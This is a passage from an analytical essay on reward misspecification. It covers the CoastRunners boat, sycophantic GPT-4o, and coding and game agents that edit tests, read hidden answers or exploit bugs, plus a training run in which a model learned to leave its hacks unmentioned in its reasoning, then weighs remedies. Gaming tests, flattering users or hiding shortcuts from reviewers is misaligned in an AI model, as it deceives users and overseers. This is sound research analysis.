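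Before the robot hand learned to fake grasps, the comparisons probably underdetermined the reward, fitting a reward for grasping and a reward for seeming to grasp equally well. Once clips of fake grasps entered the dataset, the comparisons supported the wrong reward, and more comparisons from the same camera would have made the problem worse. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge. They didn't have to decide anything new about what counts as a grasp, which suggests their objective was already settled.

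### Reward models that favour length

Designers' intentions are much less obvious when a reward model favours long answers. Designers have often stated only a general aim. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), for instance, gives the goal of models that are "useful, safe, and aligned with the needs of users and developers". This doesn't by itself determine whether a useful answer to a tax question has two paragraphs or ten.

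The people involved may also want different things. An annotator compares two answers, often about a problem that isn't hers, and extra detail can look like extra care. A user has to read the answer, perhaps while doing something else. The company pays to generate every word but also wants users to come back. Annotators often disagree about length too. Even a reward model that perfectly predicted the majority's choices could miss what users or the company want.

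Many individual comparisons are therefore unsettled unless the company has decided them. But a general pattern in a reward model's scores can still be wrong. Suppose the model adds one point for every extra 100 words, whatever the question. Some admissible reward functions may score a full answer about tax higher and others a brief one, but none gives a higher score to a 400-word reply when someone asks what day it is. The length bonus is clearly an error for that question, even if nobody can say that it is an error for the tax question. Gao and colleagues' example of a proxy that keeps rewarding length beyond the point where it helps is an error of this kind.

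So a bias towards length is usually a mixed case, as it was in the vaccine example.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that its answers favoured pleasing users over candour. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update four days later.

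OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

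A change in weights can have this effect even if every signal accurately measures what it is supposed to measure. Suppose the signals give a candid answer and a flattering one these scores:

| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal | 6 | 4 |
| User clicks | 3 | 8 |
| **Total if clicks have 20% of the weight** | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| **Total if clicks have 40% of the weight** | 4.8 | 5.6 |

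When clicks carry the larger weight in the reward, training favours flattery. If the company wanted candour, the total reward would be wrong even if the click signal predicted users' clicks perfectly.

There is good evidence that OpenAI had decided against sycophancy before it released the GPT-4o update. It had published a version of the Model Spec on 11 April, two weeks earlier. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes the Model Spec's instructions "don't be sycophantic" and to "politely push back" against requests that conflict with established principles. OpenAI also says its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. A reward function that generally preferred flattery to candour would contradict all this, so it can't be what OpenAI intended.

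However, the small number of users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. OpenAI compared their reactions with those of people using the existing model. Its other evaluations also looked good, but none of its pre-release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease and released the update.

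OpenAI seems to have corrected a mistake rather than changed what it wanted. One could argue that the decision to release the update revealed what the company really wanted, whatever its documents said, but OpenAI didn't know how the model would behave when it made that decision. After two days of watching people use the update, it concluded that the behaviour did not meet its expectations, and it later said the release was the wrong call.

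The users' approval is harder to interpret. They were in effect annotators, because their clicks supplied part of the reward, but a click records only how someone feels about one answer at one moment. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone might enjoy reading that her plan to leave her job is brilliant, click the thumbs-up button, and regret both the plan and the click a month later. Her click would then have misrepresented her own wishes as well as the company's. Other users may have wanted encouragement and still been glad of it later.

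This leaves part of the case unsettled. "Sycophantic" is vague, and people who agree that a chatbot should not flatter may still disagree about how warmly it should respond to a nervous beginner's poem. OpenAI noted that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, a single default "can't capture every preference". It planned to let users choose among several default personalities, which makes sense if some of the disagreement was about taste. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had not made deeply personal advice a primary focus, because fewer people had used ChatGPT for it a year earlier. It may never have decided how to weigh comfort against candour when someone asks about a failing marriage.

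But no plausible reading of OpenAI's aims favours the update's worst behaviour, which was fuelling users' anger and urging them to act on impulse. Much like the goblin case, the update was therefore mainly a clear error, with some unsettled questions about tone.

### The boat that never finished the race

In the best-known case with a hand-written reward, the reward did not depend on anyone's taste. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, using the game's score as the reward. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and crashing into other boats. On average, it scored about 20% more than human players without completing the course.

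The score counted the targets correctly. The game's makers had designed it for people, who already want to win a race without being given points for it. The researchers reused the score and assumed that it would reflect progress in the race. Neither group wanted the boat to circle in a lagoon, so this behavior was clearly an error. The same behavior would have been a success if the researchers had wanted only the highest score.

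Odd behaviour is not always a hack, though. Dharna and colleagues describe Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move was a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line from the edge of the board, though players learn to make one only on the third or fourth. David Silver, who led the project, recalls that some players thought the program's operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and the idea is now common knowledge among Go players.

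AlphaGo's designers and the people watching it all wanted it to win, so the result could correct the viewers' first impression. Someone who wanted the boat to race would not think any better of its circling after learning that it had a record score. An immediate feeling that something has gone wrong is therefore useful evidence, but it is more useful if it remains after a full explanation of what the system was doing.

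### Coding agents that pass the tests

Developers often train coding agents by running the agents' code against a finite set of tests, usually written by a person. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that sorts lists, and the tests check three lists. An agent can pass by recognising those three lists and returning the right answer for each, without being able to sort any others. According to Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes returned the expected values in this way or changed the test files.

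Like Jones's past sums, the three lists fit a peculiar function as well as the intended one. The peculiar function sorts those three lists correctly and fails on every other list. Only a Kripkean sceptic would say that the programmer might have meant it. Programmers write tests to check whether code does a job, and other programmers know this. The request to sort lists settles which function the programmer meant, even though more than one function passes the tests.

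This kind of hacking has been common. Roth and colleagues report that METR, which evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 hacked in 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. They also describe ImpossibleBench, for which Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini changed the tests in existing coding problems so that no legitimate solution could pass. Any agent that passes must have taken a shortcut, such as editing the tests, so researchers can detect hacking without judging the agent's intentions.

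Even when a task is impossible to complete as specified, the intended objective may be unsettled. Suppose the description says to round prices up, but a test passes only if they are rounded down, with no indication of which takes priority. The user may not have decided between them. An agent that rounds down has followed one of the two conflicting instructions, while an agent that deletes the test has followed neither. The ideal response is probably to stop and report the conflict.

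If agents hacked only because their instructions did not forbid it, an explicit ban should stop them. *Reward Hacking*, a web page summarising tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives the following hacking rates on impossible tasks. In the computer-use tasks, the model had to operate a graphical interface.

| | No instruction against hacking | Instruction against hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
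| Coding, Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Computer use, Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Computer use, Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |

*Reward Hacking* notes that Mythos Preview responded more to the instruction than Opus 4.6 did. Perhaps it had taken the lack of an instruction as permission. Or it might already have recognised that nobody wanted the shortcut, and given this more weight once it had an explicit instruction. The 20% of coding attempts in which it still hacked are clear errors under either explanation. The increase in hacking by Opus 4.6 in the computer-use tasks may be chance, but we would not expect it if a lack of clarity were the whole problem.

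### Games with the answers left in a file

Roth and colleagues deliberately left some instructions incomplete. They had agents play 21 text-based games, including Wordle, Sudoku and Battleship, with access to a simulated file system. They planted opportunities to cheat and wrote software to record whether an agent took them. The prompts for their main comparison told agents to follow the rules of the game but did not say how they could use the files. In Wordle, for example, the prompt did not prohibit opening the file that contained the answer.

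Twelve models each played every game in five runs of three consecutive games. A run counted as hacked if the agent took a planted opportunity at least once, which happened in 17.2% of runs on average. The rates for individual models ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast, and agents took some opportunities much more often than others.

| Planted opportunity | Example | Average share of runs |
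|---|---|---|
| Exploit a bug in the game | Put a large disk on a smaller one in Tower of Hanoi | 34.8% |
| Read the opponent's instructions | See an opponent's secret role in a negotiation | 17.5% |
| Read a hidden solution | Open the file containing the Wordle answer | 12.7% |
| Edit what the opponent reads | Add text to the opponent's messages in Battleship | 3.8% |

The researchers had a definite objective here, even though their prompts were ambiguous. They had to decide beforehand what counted as a hack so that their software could detect one. By their standard, opening the solution file was clearly an error, although the prompt did not mention it. This fits the explanation that the objective is definite but the agent's evidence does not reveal it. An ordinary user might have no such standard. Someone who gives an agent a crossword and access to her files may want a fair attempt, may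 want just the answers, or may not have thought about it.

Roth and colleagues think this ambiguity is probably unavoidable, because a task description can't list every permitted and forbidden action. Nay (2023), in *Law Informs Code*, compares the problem with contracts, whose parties can't foresee everything that might happen. The law deals with this partly through general standards, which people learn to apply to new situations. A builder isn't allowed to knock down a neighbour's wall just because his contract doesn't mention it. If a similar shared understanding covers games, an agent can recognise that reading the solution is cheating without a written rule. But Nay also calls human goals "inherently vague", and a shared standard, like a contract, can leave some cases unsettled.

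Several results suggest that what the prompts left out doesn't explain most of the hacking. Exploiting bugs was the most common hack, even though most of the bugs let agents break a rule of the game. In Tower of Hanoi, for example, a player may never put a larger disk on a smaller one, even if the software allows it. But some of these cases may be accidents. In Minesweeper, revealing a square a second time exposed the mines, and an agent could do that by mistake.

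In an experiment with five models and three puzzles, Roth and colleagues found that most models hacked more as the puzzles got harder. They made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses, and the other two harder by adding disks or shuffling the tiles more. The prompts left just as much unsaid in the easy games, so the models must have been responding to something else, presumably the lower chance of winning honestly.

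The researchers then varied the instructions for the same five models. Some prompts gave only the rules of the game, others told the agent to follow them strictly, and others explicitly prohibited hacking and unintended behaviour. Every model hacked less as the instructions became stricter, but some hacking continued even when the prompt prohibited it.

Finally, some models wrote in their reasoning that they were cheating. They acknowledged the rules and dismissed legitimate ways to play before taking the shortcut. In runs of ten Wordle games, a model that had hacked once almost always did so again. Roth and colleagues see this as evidence of deliberate exploitation, although they accept that an agent may sometimes open a file out of curiosity. When a model describes its own move as cheating, it classifies the move as the researchers do, so it is hard to blame the wording of the prompt.

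AI companies also reported several incidents in 2026 in which agents overstepped their instructions on real systems. Which explanation fits each incident depends on whether the instructions, or a shared understanding of them, had already ruled out what the agent did.

### A penalty on the wrong text

Google provided an unusually clear example of a reward that departed from a stated intention. Its policy is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally affected this text, and Google gives the run as an example of why it has the policy.

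Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that no production model depended on. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

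If those features fairly measure how often the model hacked, it hacked about 126 times at the end of training for every 100 times at the start. Hacks it did not mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. The model had mostly learned to talk less about its hacks. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

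If two attempts use the same shortcut but the model admits it in its reasoning in only one, the penalty favours the attempt without the admission. This is a clear error, because Google wanted the opposite. Staff who read the reasoning could catch the shortcut only if the model mentioned it. People at Google might disagree about how serious a particular shortcut is, or even whether it counts as one, but that would not affect this comparison.

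### The cases together

None of these incidents is purely a case of an unsettled objective. For comparison, the table also includes the goblins and the request to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, which Zhang and colleagues' annotators could reasonably judge either way.

| Case | Source of the reward | What the designers had said or decided | Do informed judges agree? | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
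| Simulated hand, 2017 | Comparisons of video clips | Grasp the ball | Yes | Clear error |
| Boat race, 2016 | The game's score | Race around the course | Yes | Clear error |
| Code that only passes tests | Hand-written tests | Do the task that the tests check | Yes, unless the tests contradict the description | Clear error |
| Planted hacks in text games, 2026 | Winning the game | Which acts count as hacks, though the prompts did not list them | Mostly | Clear error, partly hidden from the agent |
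| Google's misplaced penalty, 2026 | A penalty for taking shortcuts | Do not penalise written reasoning | Yes | Clear error |
| Flattering GPT-4o, 2025 | Several signals, including user clicks | "Don't be sycophantic" | Yes on flattery, less on warmth | Mixed, mainly clear error |
| Goblins | A reward for a playful style | Use language playfully | Yes on answers without the Nerdy personality, less on those with it | Mixed |
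| Reward models that favour length | Comparisons of answers | Often only a general aim | Yes on padding, no on detail | Mixed |
| Pretending to be a PostgreSQL server | Comparisons of answers | Nothing known about this choice | No | Unsettled, unless the designers had decided |

People publish cases of reward hacking because they are striking, so we can't infer from this table that most reward hacking consists of clear errors. A boat on fire is more likely to be reported than an answer that was slightly longer than some readers liked. Dharna and colleagues chose their 26 anecdotes because the behaviour surprised researchers. In one of them, an agent sought out drug-induced hallucinations in a video game so that it would appear to succeed.

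This kind of selection can reverse the proportions. Imagine 100 episodes in which training produced a result somebody disliked, of which 20 were clear errors and 80 were unsettled. If people published half of the clear errors and one in 20 of the unsettled cases, readers would see ten clear errors and four unsettled cases. Clear errors would make up 71% of the published cases but only 20% of all episodes.

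Tests of agents introduce a similar bias. ImpossibleBench and the text games count only behaviour that their designers had already defined as a hack. They leave out behaviour nobody had considered before the test, where an unsettled objective seems most likely.

Some clear errors are missing from the published record too. The simulated hand became famous because someone noticed that it was not holding the ball. Unmentioned shortcuts, like those Google's model took, are harder to notice, and a reward that slightly favours false but plausible answers may never produce a single case striking enough to report.

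## Which remedies suit which explanation

Suppose users complain that the vaccine company's assistant writes explanations that are too long. The comparisons may already favour short explanations, in which case the reward model has learned badly from good data. Or the designers may have chosen short explanations, but the comparisons don't show it, so the objective is hidden. Or perhaps nobody chose a length, so the objective is unsettled. The complaints would be the same in all three cases, but a remedy that suits one case can waste money or make the problem worse in another.

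### More comparisons of the same kind

If the reward model has learned badly from good data, more of the same data usually helps, as the extra comparisons about padding did in the vaccine example.

More data can't resolve a real division of opinion. Suppose 60% of all possible annotators prefer the short explanation and 40% prefer the long one. If the company asks n of them, its estimate of the 60% share has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / n).

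| Annotators asked | Standard error | Where 95% of estimates fall |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.049 | 50% to 70% |
| 1,000 | 0.015 | 57% to 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 59% to 61% |

With 10,000 annotators the company knows the split almost exactly, but the annotators still disagree. The calculation assumes each comparison comes from a different person. If 50 annotators with fixed tastes each supply 200 comparisons, the company has only 50 opinions, and the standard error stays near 0.07.

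Collecting more comparisons from the same source doesn't reveal a hidden objective. If the annotators never learned that the designers prefer short explanations, another 10,000 comparisons from them won't reflect that preference.

### Different questions

To find a hidden objective, a developer needs a kind of evidence that the existing data lack. The easiest way to get it is often to ask the designers. When there are too many pairs to ask about, the developer can use the reward model's uncertainty to choose among them.

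*RewardUQ* (2026) compares reward models that give each answer a score and a margin of error. If the short explanation scores 6 ± 2 and the long one 7 ± 2, the ranges overlap, and another label for this pair could help. If the margins are only 0.2, another label would probably add little.

A reward model's uncertainty comes partly from limited data and partly from noise or disagreement in the labels. Developers often estimate the first kind by comparing the scores of several reward models, called an ensemble. They can estimate the second kind with models that learn an average and a variance for each answer's score. Collecting more labels reduces only the first kind. If annotators split 60 to 40 over two answers, every model in the ensemble will predict that split once it has enough data, and developers then need to find out why the annotators disagree.

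Low accuracy doesn't always mean that a reward model needs more data. *RewardUQ* counts a prediction as correct if the model scores the annotator's chosen answer higher. On pairs that divide people 60 to 40, even a perfect model would be right only 60% of the time.

### Helping people to judge

Giving annotators more time, information or explanation may also improve their judgments, and this can be the best remedy when a question has a correct answer. An annotator who learns how far away the Moon is will probably stop preferring the false answer about the Great Wall.

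On other questions, the extra help may create a preference instead of uncovering one, because people often form preferences as they answer. Changing the type of question can even reverse them. In experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971, people considered pairs of bets with similar expected values, one offering a high chance of a small prize and the other a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the bet they were likelier to win but set a higher selling price on the other. Neither choosing nor pricing is obviously the better measure of what they wanted.

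The vaccine company could have the same problem. Annotators might choose the short explanation in a direct comparison because it is easier to read, but rate the long one higher for usefulness because it covers more. Suppose the company gives them an hour and an expert adviser, and 90% settle on the short explanation. That figure alone doesn't show whether they discovered a preference they already had or formed a new one.

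The company could test whether the order of the arguments affects annotators' preferences by presenting the case for brevity first to a random half of them and the case for fullness first to the rest. If 85% of one group and 30% of the other settle on the short explanation, the order is helping to create the preference. If 90% of each group settle on it, the order made little difference, though the adviser's own taste might still have influenced everyone.

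Even a new preference can rest on a corrected mistake. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that some preferences result from predicting how a community will react, and so are "not a primitive of choice". An annotator might reject the long explanation because she expects readers to find it patronising, then change her mind when she learns that they don't. She was wrong about the readers, but that doesn't mean she had wanted the long explanation all along.

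A company can reasonably create a standard if it needs one. But it should record the standard as a decision, so that nobody later treats it as proof that the earlier outputs were mistakes.

### Penalising uncertainty

Developers can also make training more cautious where the reward is uncertain. With an ensemble, they can use the average of the members' scores, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three are limits or approximations of one formula:

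adjusted reward = −β log(average of exp(−r / β))

Here r is a member's score. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the weight of the KL penalty, though the two could differ. A large β gives nearly the average score, and a β close to zero gives nearly the lowest.

Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer 8 points and the other two give it 2. The average is 6.8.

| | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
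|---|---|---|---|
| Full formula | 6.5 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Average minus variance / 2β | 6.5 | 3.6 | −25.2 |

The variance penalty is exact if the scores follow a normal distribution, but these scores form two clusters. Hahami and colleagues point out that at small values of β, the penalty can push the reward below the lowest score from any member. They still recommend it as a default for small ensembles, which give poor estimates of the finer details of a distribution.

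Penalizing differences among the ten models' scores helps if the two low scores reflect a real fault. It doesn't help with an error that all ten models share, because their scores won't differ. When the data don't reveal the intended objective, the models may have learned different rewards that all fit the data, and caution limits the damage until somebody asks the designers what they intended.

In unsettled cases, caution can set a policy that nobody at the company has considered. Suppose the ensemble's scores match the three admissible functions in the vaccine example, so the short explanation scores 8, 5 and 7, and the long one scores 5, 8 and 6. Suppose also that a medium-length explanation scores 6 on all three. A worst-case rule selects the medium one because its lowest score is 6, while the lowest score of each of the others is 5. Yet every admissible function ranks one of the other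 explanations higher. The company may be happy with a compromise that nobody dislikes much, but choosing one is a policy about length, and here it would result from the training code rather than from a decision by the company.

### A method that combines two kinds of disagreement

Singha's method, Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting, measures disagreement among models and among annotators. Five estimators predict how much reward an action will eventually earn, and μ is their average prediction. The standard deviation of the predictions is σₘ. Three simulated annotators also rate the action, and the standard deviation of their ratings is σₕ. With the settings in the main experiments, the agent usually picks the action with the highest value of

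μ / (1 + σₘ + σₕ)

It still acts at random some of the time in order to explore.

Singha tested the method in grid worlds where reaching a goal earned 10 points. Trap squares earned 4 points in the reward the agent saw but lowered its score under the true objective. In the last 100 episodes on the largest grid, a standard agent entered traps about 4,290 times and Singha's agent 274 times. But Singha's agent earned an average reward of only 1.23, so it may have avoided the traps without often reaching the goal.

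On the smallest grid, the standard agent made about 16 trap visits per episode. An agent that measured model and annotator disagreement but didn't act on either still made 13.5. Discounting for model disagreement alone reduced the visits to 4, discounting for annotator disagreement alone to 9, and discounting for both to close to zero.

The method measures the two kinds of disagreement separately, but its score combines them. Suppose two actions each have an expected value of 6. Only the models disagree about the first, by 1 point, and only the annotators disagree about the second, by the same amount. Both actions score 3, although the first calls for more data and the second may call for a decision about the objective. When the expected value is negative, disagreement can also raise the score instead of lowering it. For example, dividing −4 by 2 gives −2.

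The experiments also don't show how the method would treat an unsettled objective. According to the paper's appendix, each simulated annotator reported the true reward plus random noise, and one was much noisier at the traps than elsewhere. The objective was therefore settled, and disagreement was a sign of danger because the simulation was set up that way. Real annotators may disagree about harmless matters like length and agree on a false answer. Singha acknowledges that the method still needs testing with real people.

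### Learning how preferences vary

Other methods are designed to model people's disagreement directly. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' choices but isn't in the reward model's input. One example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less.

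Suppose the information makes an answer one point worse for 80% of users and 20 points better for the other 20%. It adds 3.2 points on average, but 80% of comparisons go against it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training ranks answers by their average chance of beating another answer, a voting rule called the Borda count, which leaves out how much each person gains or loses. They also prove that even unlimited comparisons can't always reveal which answer has the higher average value.

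If the company wants to help students afford college, the low score for grant information is a clear error. If it has never decided how to weigh a large benefit to a few people against a small cost to many, the objective may be unsettled. A better estimate of the average benefit wouldn't determine how to weigh them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' alternative learns a range of possible scores for each answer, much like the models with an average and a spread in *Diverging Preferences*. They tested it on HH-RLHF, in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, but the reward model had no information about which standard each annotator had used. For one version of the method, differences between answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when it was trained only on the helpfulness data, 77% when it was trained only on the harmlessness data, and 53% when it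 was trained on both. The drop correctly suggested that relevant information was missing from the combined data.

They then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of these prompts. Another version of their method preferred it for 32.1% when it used average scores, but for only 13.4% when it ranked each answer by a score near the bottom of that answer's range. Ranking by the lower score did not reduce accuracy on ordinary questions about helpfulness.

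Caution worked well here because one of the two standards clearly ruled out the harmful answers. When the intended objective is unsettled, caution can give a small minority great influence. Suppose one explanation has an average score of 7 with a standard deviation of 2, and a blander one has an average of 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the scores are normally distributed, the first percentiles are about 2.3 and 3.8, so the cautious rule selects the blander explanation.

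The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) interprets the variance in such models as ambiguity inherent in human data. But Siththaranjan and colleagues count both irrational choices and differences in values as hidden context, and their model doesn't separate the two.

The shape of the range may also be a sign of disagreement. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that its learned scores formed several peaks more often on examples where people disagreed more. Like a wide spread, though, several peaks don't show why people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues encourage designers to examine the answers their method flags, which is probably the best use of the method when the cause of the disagreement is unknown.

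### Rewriting rules and telling judges how to read them

If nobody has settled a question, the company can decide it, for example by making its written rules more precise. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether more precise rules make AI judges more consistent. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude and asked five open-weight models whether answers in real chatbot conversations complied with them.

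They measured disagreement by entropy. For yes-or-no verdicts from five judges, it is 0 if all five agree, 0.72 if they split four to one, and 0.97 if they split three to two. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the 1,000 conversations in a first test. The judges split in 94% of conversations on a rule that the answer must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", among other rights.

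The researchers took the five rules with the highest average entropy and tested them on 5,000 conversations. They gave the judges either no guidance on interpretation or one of 12 instructions based on legal practice. For example, a judge might have to follow the ordinary meaning of the words, consider the rule's purpose, or treat anything missing from a list as deliberately left out. The table shows the average entropy with no instruction and the lowest and highest averages among the 12 instructions.

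| What the rule asks for | No instruction | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Make few assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Want only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |

Most instructions made the judges more consistent, but none worked best for every rule. The instruction to treat a list as complete produced the most agreement on equality and human control, but the least improvement on assumptions about the user. Some instructions also made the judges disagree about conversations they had previously agreed on.

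In the second experiment, on rewriting rules, He and colleagues had a single judge model apply each of the 12 instructions. They selected the five rules on which its verdicts varied most, which were not the same five as before. A smaller model then proposed new wordings. In one version, it saw examples that had caused disagreement, and the researchers kept the wording with the lowest entropy. In another, they trained it with a reward for consistent verdicts and small edits.

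Seven people checked whether the new wordings changed the rules' meaning. The best wordings that passed cut the average entropy on the 5,000 conversations from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10.

Greater consistency doesn't mean the rules became more correct. One original rule required answers to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, while the new version only forbade promoting or condoning them. A pasta recipe clearly complies with the new rule, but it is hard to say that it opposes torture. The revision is sensible, and most of the seven people thought it kept the original meaning. But it settles whether answers unrelated to torture comply, which the original wording left open, and the people who wrote the original rule took no part in that choice.

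Another revision replaced a rule that answers should minimise long-term risks for humanity with one requiring "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Judges can easily agree on whether an answer contains a song, but hardly anyone would want this rule. The seven people rated the change −0.86 on average, on a scale where −1 means the meaning has changed significantly. He et al. acknowledge that consistency doesn't guarantee a match with the rule-maker's intent.

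Low entropy across one model's readings doesn't imply that different models will agree. The rule about equality caused the most disagreement among the five judges. But when one of those judges applied it under 12 different instructions, the rule was among the most stable of the 56, with an entropy of about 0.03. The models must have differed in ways that changing the instructions didn't reproduce.

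If a judge has misread a clear rule, new wording may help the judge apply it, but the company has nothing to decide. If the writers had a definite intention that they failed to express, they should check that the new wording expresses it. If they had no definite intention, rewriting the rule means deciding what it should require, and someone with authority over the objective should make that decision.

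### Leaving a gap for someone to fill

Instead of deciding everything in advance, the company can let the assistant ask the user for clarification, such as whether she wants a brief explanation or a full one. Suppose the question annoys a user enough to lower her satisfaction by half a point, and the wrong length lowers it by three points. If users divide evenly, guessing lowers satisfaction by 1.5 points on average, so asking is better. If only 5% want the full version, it is better to give everyone the brief one without asking, since that lowers satisfaction by only 0.15 points on average.

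Asking the user what she wants works well if she knows and the company has left the choice to her. If she has no preference, asking may create one. Asking also can't settle matters that aren't hers to decide, such as whether the assistant may give dangerous information.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a capable system's willingness to seek human input might be a sign that it shares people's aims. But they warn that a system could ask only when the answer would do little to hinder its own aims. The number of questions a system asks is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that it shares people's aims.

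The same paper, like Nay's, compares rewards with incomplete contracts. Parties deliberately leave some gaps in contracts because they expect to renegotiate or to let a better-informed third party fill them later. A company that hasn't seen how people use its assistant could reasonably leave gaps in the assistant's reward to fill later.

Many apparent gaps already have an answer, as with Nay's builder and the neighbour's wall. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker carrying boxes across a room who walks round a vase because she knows others would blame her for breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would ignore the vase. They propose building AI that can predict what a community would condemn.

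The answer changes if the boxes contain medical equipment that patients urgently need. The question becomes harder if those patients regard the vase as sacred and believe that breaking it will slow their recovery. The community may have no settled answer, in which case an AI can't find one by predicting the community's reaction. People can take such disputes to a court, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield leave open whether AI will need institutions of its own.

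A contract can leave a case unsettled until a judge considers it, but this is difficult with a reward model, because the model scores every answer and training acts on the scores immediately. Until someone decides between short and long explanations, the company could reward them equally. In theory, training with a KL penalty would then keep their relative frequency the same as in the reference model. This isn't neutral, since it preserves the existing mix, but it prevents a slight majority from becoming near-uniform behaviour before anyone decides. The company also has to say who will decide.

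Once the company decides what it wants, a hard limit may not express that decision well. LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, argue that systems which maximise a reward under explicit constraints tend to end up at the edge of what the constraints allow. If a reward favours length and the company adds a limit of 400 words, the assistant may write close to 400 words even when someone asks what day it is. This doesn't happen in every optimisation problem, but it is a good reason to correct the reward as well as add the limit.

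Contract theory also suggests a remedy for some clear errors. If an employer can measure only part of a job, a strong incentive for that part draws effort away from the rest. Paying teachers by test scores, for example, encourages them to spend less time on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. Similarly, a developer who can measure completeness but not clarity may get better explanations by giving completeness less weight. This requires knowing that clarity matters, so it doesn't help if the developer hasn't decided how to balance the two.

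### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

A company that mistakes one fault for another will choose the wrong remedy. The table's rows show the actual situation, and its columns show what the company believes.

| | Believes the model learned badly | Believes the objective is hidden | Believes the case is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model learned badly | Correct | Asks designers for what the data already show | Votes on a question that has an answer |
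| Objective is hidden | Buys comparisons that can't reveal it | Correct | Overrides its own earlier decision |
| Case is unsettled | Measures the same split more precisely | Presses designers to recall an intention they never had | Correct |

Buying more labels mostly wastes money when the intended objective was never settled. At a dollar a label, going from 1,000 annotators to 10,000 costs another $9,000 and only makes the 60% figure more precise. The expense may also make the result look like a discovery, and staff could then dismiss the other 40% as mistaken, though those annotators only wanted a longer explanation.

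Pressing the designers can do similar harm. When people in Wu's experiment were told they had chosen an answer they had actually rejected, most of them defended it. Designers who are told they must have had a view about length might also come up with one and sincerely believe they had held it from the start.

Voting can make things worse when the question has a correct answer. If 60% of people believe that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, a majority of a random panel of 101 people will vote for the false answer about 98% of the time. The company might then write that answer into its guidelines, and reviewers would mark true answers as violations.

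It therefore makes sense to check the facts and ask the designers before holding a vote. This usually takes little effort, and if the company finds nothing, it can still make a decision. If the designers have left and kept no notes, the company may never learn what they had chosen. It then has to decide again, and should record the decision as a new one.
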